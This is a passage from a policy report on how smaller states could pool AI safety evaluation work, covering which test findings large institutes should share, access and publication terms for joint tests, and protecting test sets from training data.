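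Interest in Britain's work grew in April 2026, when its institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. The technology secretary, Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*). But a country can learn how to run such a test without having access to the model.

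Companies may become somewhat more open to outside testing. Leading developers have promised outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). But a developer will want to know that evaluators can keep its secrets, and RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) includes a matrix of kinds of access and their risks. Pooling would probably help here. Ten small states could afford one secure laboratory and one vetted team more easily than ten of each, and the developer would have only one security arrangement to check.

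### What larger institutes should share

Smaller states that cannot test an unreleased model could still ask for the findings of an institute that did. In 2024 Adan, Guest and Araujo urged the Network's members to decide which kinds of information to share and to set up ways of sharing it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) gives a detailed answer from the point of view of the British and American institutes.

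Thurnherr uses a few questions to sort information into three groups. She first asks whether sharing it would build trust, skills or agreement between institutes. If so, she asks whether it belongs to a company, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or threaten national security.

| Advice to the British and American institutes | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share with the Network by default | Standards for testing and managing risk, test software, definitions of AI incidents, lessons on running an institute |
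| Decide case by case | Early research, detailed test methods, forecasts of risks and capabilities, test results once the model is on the market |
| Do not share by default | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, weights and other company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

A ministry deciding whether to buy a model would gain most from detailed test results once the model is on sale, but Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share them. She fears that developers who disliked the sharing might stop cooperating with the institute. Because developers give access voluntarily, a large institute is limited in what it can tell other governments as well as in what it can see.

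Thurnherr argues that sharing also serves the large institutes' own interests. Other teams could take on some of their work, and developers would face fewer conflicting demands if governments agreed on methods. But she warns that too much sharing could leave every institute using the same methods. Her framework reflects the interests of two states that have leading developers to protect. A state that only buys AI would probably put more weight on early warning.

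The Canadian institute recommends that evaluators share more, in a paper published by the Canadian ministry ISED. It says they should be as open as possible, with different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and developers. For example, an evaluator could withhold a jailbreak method from the public but send it securely to a government institute, such as a member of the Network. The institute also asks evaluators to disclose any conflicts of interest and give a margin of error.

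A shared institute could use these levels to ask for specific information about a risk. Suppose Britain finds that a model can break into an old version of some hospital software. It might say publicly only that the model is good at hacking, but it could tell the shared institute which version was at risk. The institute could then tell hospitals in its member states to update the software, without anyone passing on the method of attack. At present, The Star reports, Britain's institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, and a shared institute would want to be included.

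### Terms to put in an agreement

Adan and colleagues use their findings to propose conditions for future joint tests. Each participant should lead the work on at least one type of harm, get direct access to models and computing, and be free to publish and reuse what it helped to build. The access terms should be in writing and last several years. The table compares these conditions with what Kenya had in the third exercise. The clauses in the last column, including the time limits, are examples of what a shared institute could propose to a larger evaluator.

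| Term | Kenya's position in 2025 | Possible clause |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | No record of running models | The institute gets its own account and computing time, and may rerun any joint test |
| Right to lead | Wrote tasks but did not lead a set of tests or decide the scoring | The institute leads one type of harm in each exercise, including the marking guide |
| Publication | Staff credited as co-authors | The institute may publish its own findings after 30 days. A developer may ask it to remove dangerous details but may not change its conclusions |
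| Reuse | No documented right to reuse the tests | The institute keeps the tasks, tools and logs, and may use them on other models |
| Renewal | Length and renewal of access not reported | The agreement lasts three years, covers new versions of a model and requires a year's notice to end |

The larger evaluator could reasonably object that giving everyone direct access would make results less consistent. In the pilot, three experienced teams got different scores for the same model, and Singapore later avoided much of this inconsistency by running the main tests itself. But Japan and Australia reran the chatbot tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. A shared institute could likewise repeat enough of the leader's main tests to find mistakes and learn how the tests work.

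The right to lead could begin with part of an exercise. An East African institute, for example, could start with mobile-money fraud in Kiswahili. Its staff would decide which scams to include, what an agent would have to do to fail, and whether a machine marker was good enough to use. They might require the marker to agree with local reviewers on at least 90 per cent of a sample of 300 tasks, a sample size that would give a margin of error of about three percentage points. Neither marker in the third exercise would have met that standard in any language.

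The right to publish would be the hardest term to win for an unreleased model, because the developer could refuse access. The institute could accept a longer delay before publishing on such models and insist on full publication rights for models already on sale. It should be more careful about promising to stay silent about urgent dangers. The agreement could let it warn its member governments at once, in confidence, even if the public report had to wait.

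Letting partners reuse the tests is easy, but they must keep the tests out of future models' training data. ISED therefore recommends keeping a large part of each test secret. Under such a rule, Kenya's institute could keep and reuse its fraud tasks, as could every other partner with a copy, but all of them would have to protect their copies.

All twelve African projects relied on time-limited resources. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of computing reserved for it. A long-term agreement with a larger evaluator could fill that gap. The evaluator can promise software, computing, test data and staff time. It cannot promise early access to a company's models, because the company or its government might withdraw that access, but it can agree to tell its partners promptly when it loses access to a model.

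The shared institute's members would need similar protection. An institute in Nairobi could easily run every test itself and ask Uganda and Tanzania only for translations, leaving them in much the same position as Kenya in the third exercise. The founding agreement could prevent this by giving every member a log-in to the test platform, copies of the tests for its own systems and a turn at leading a test.
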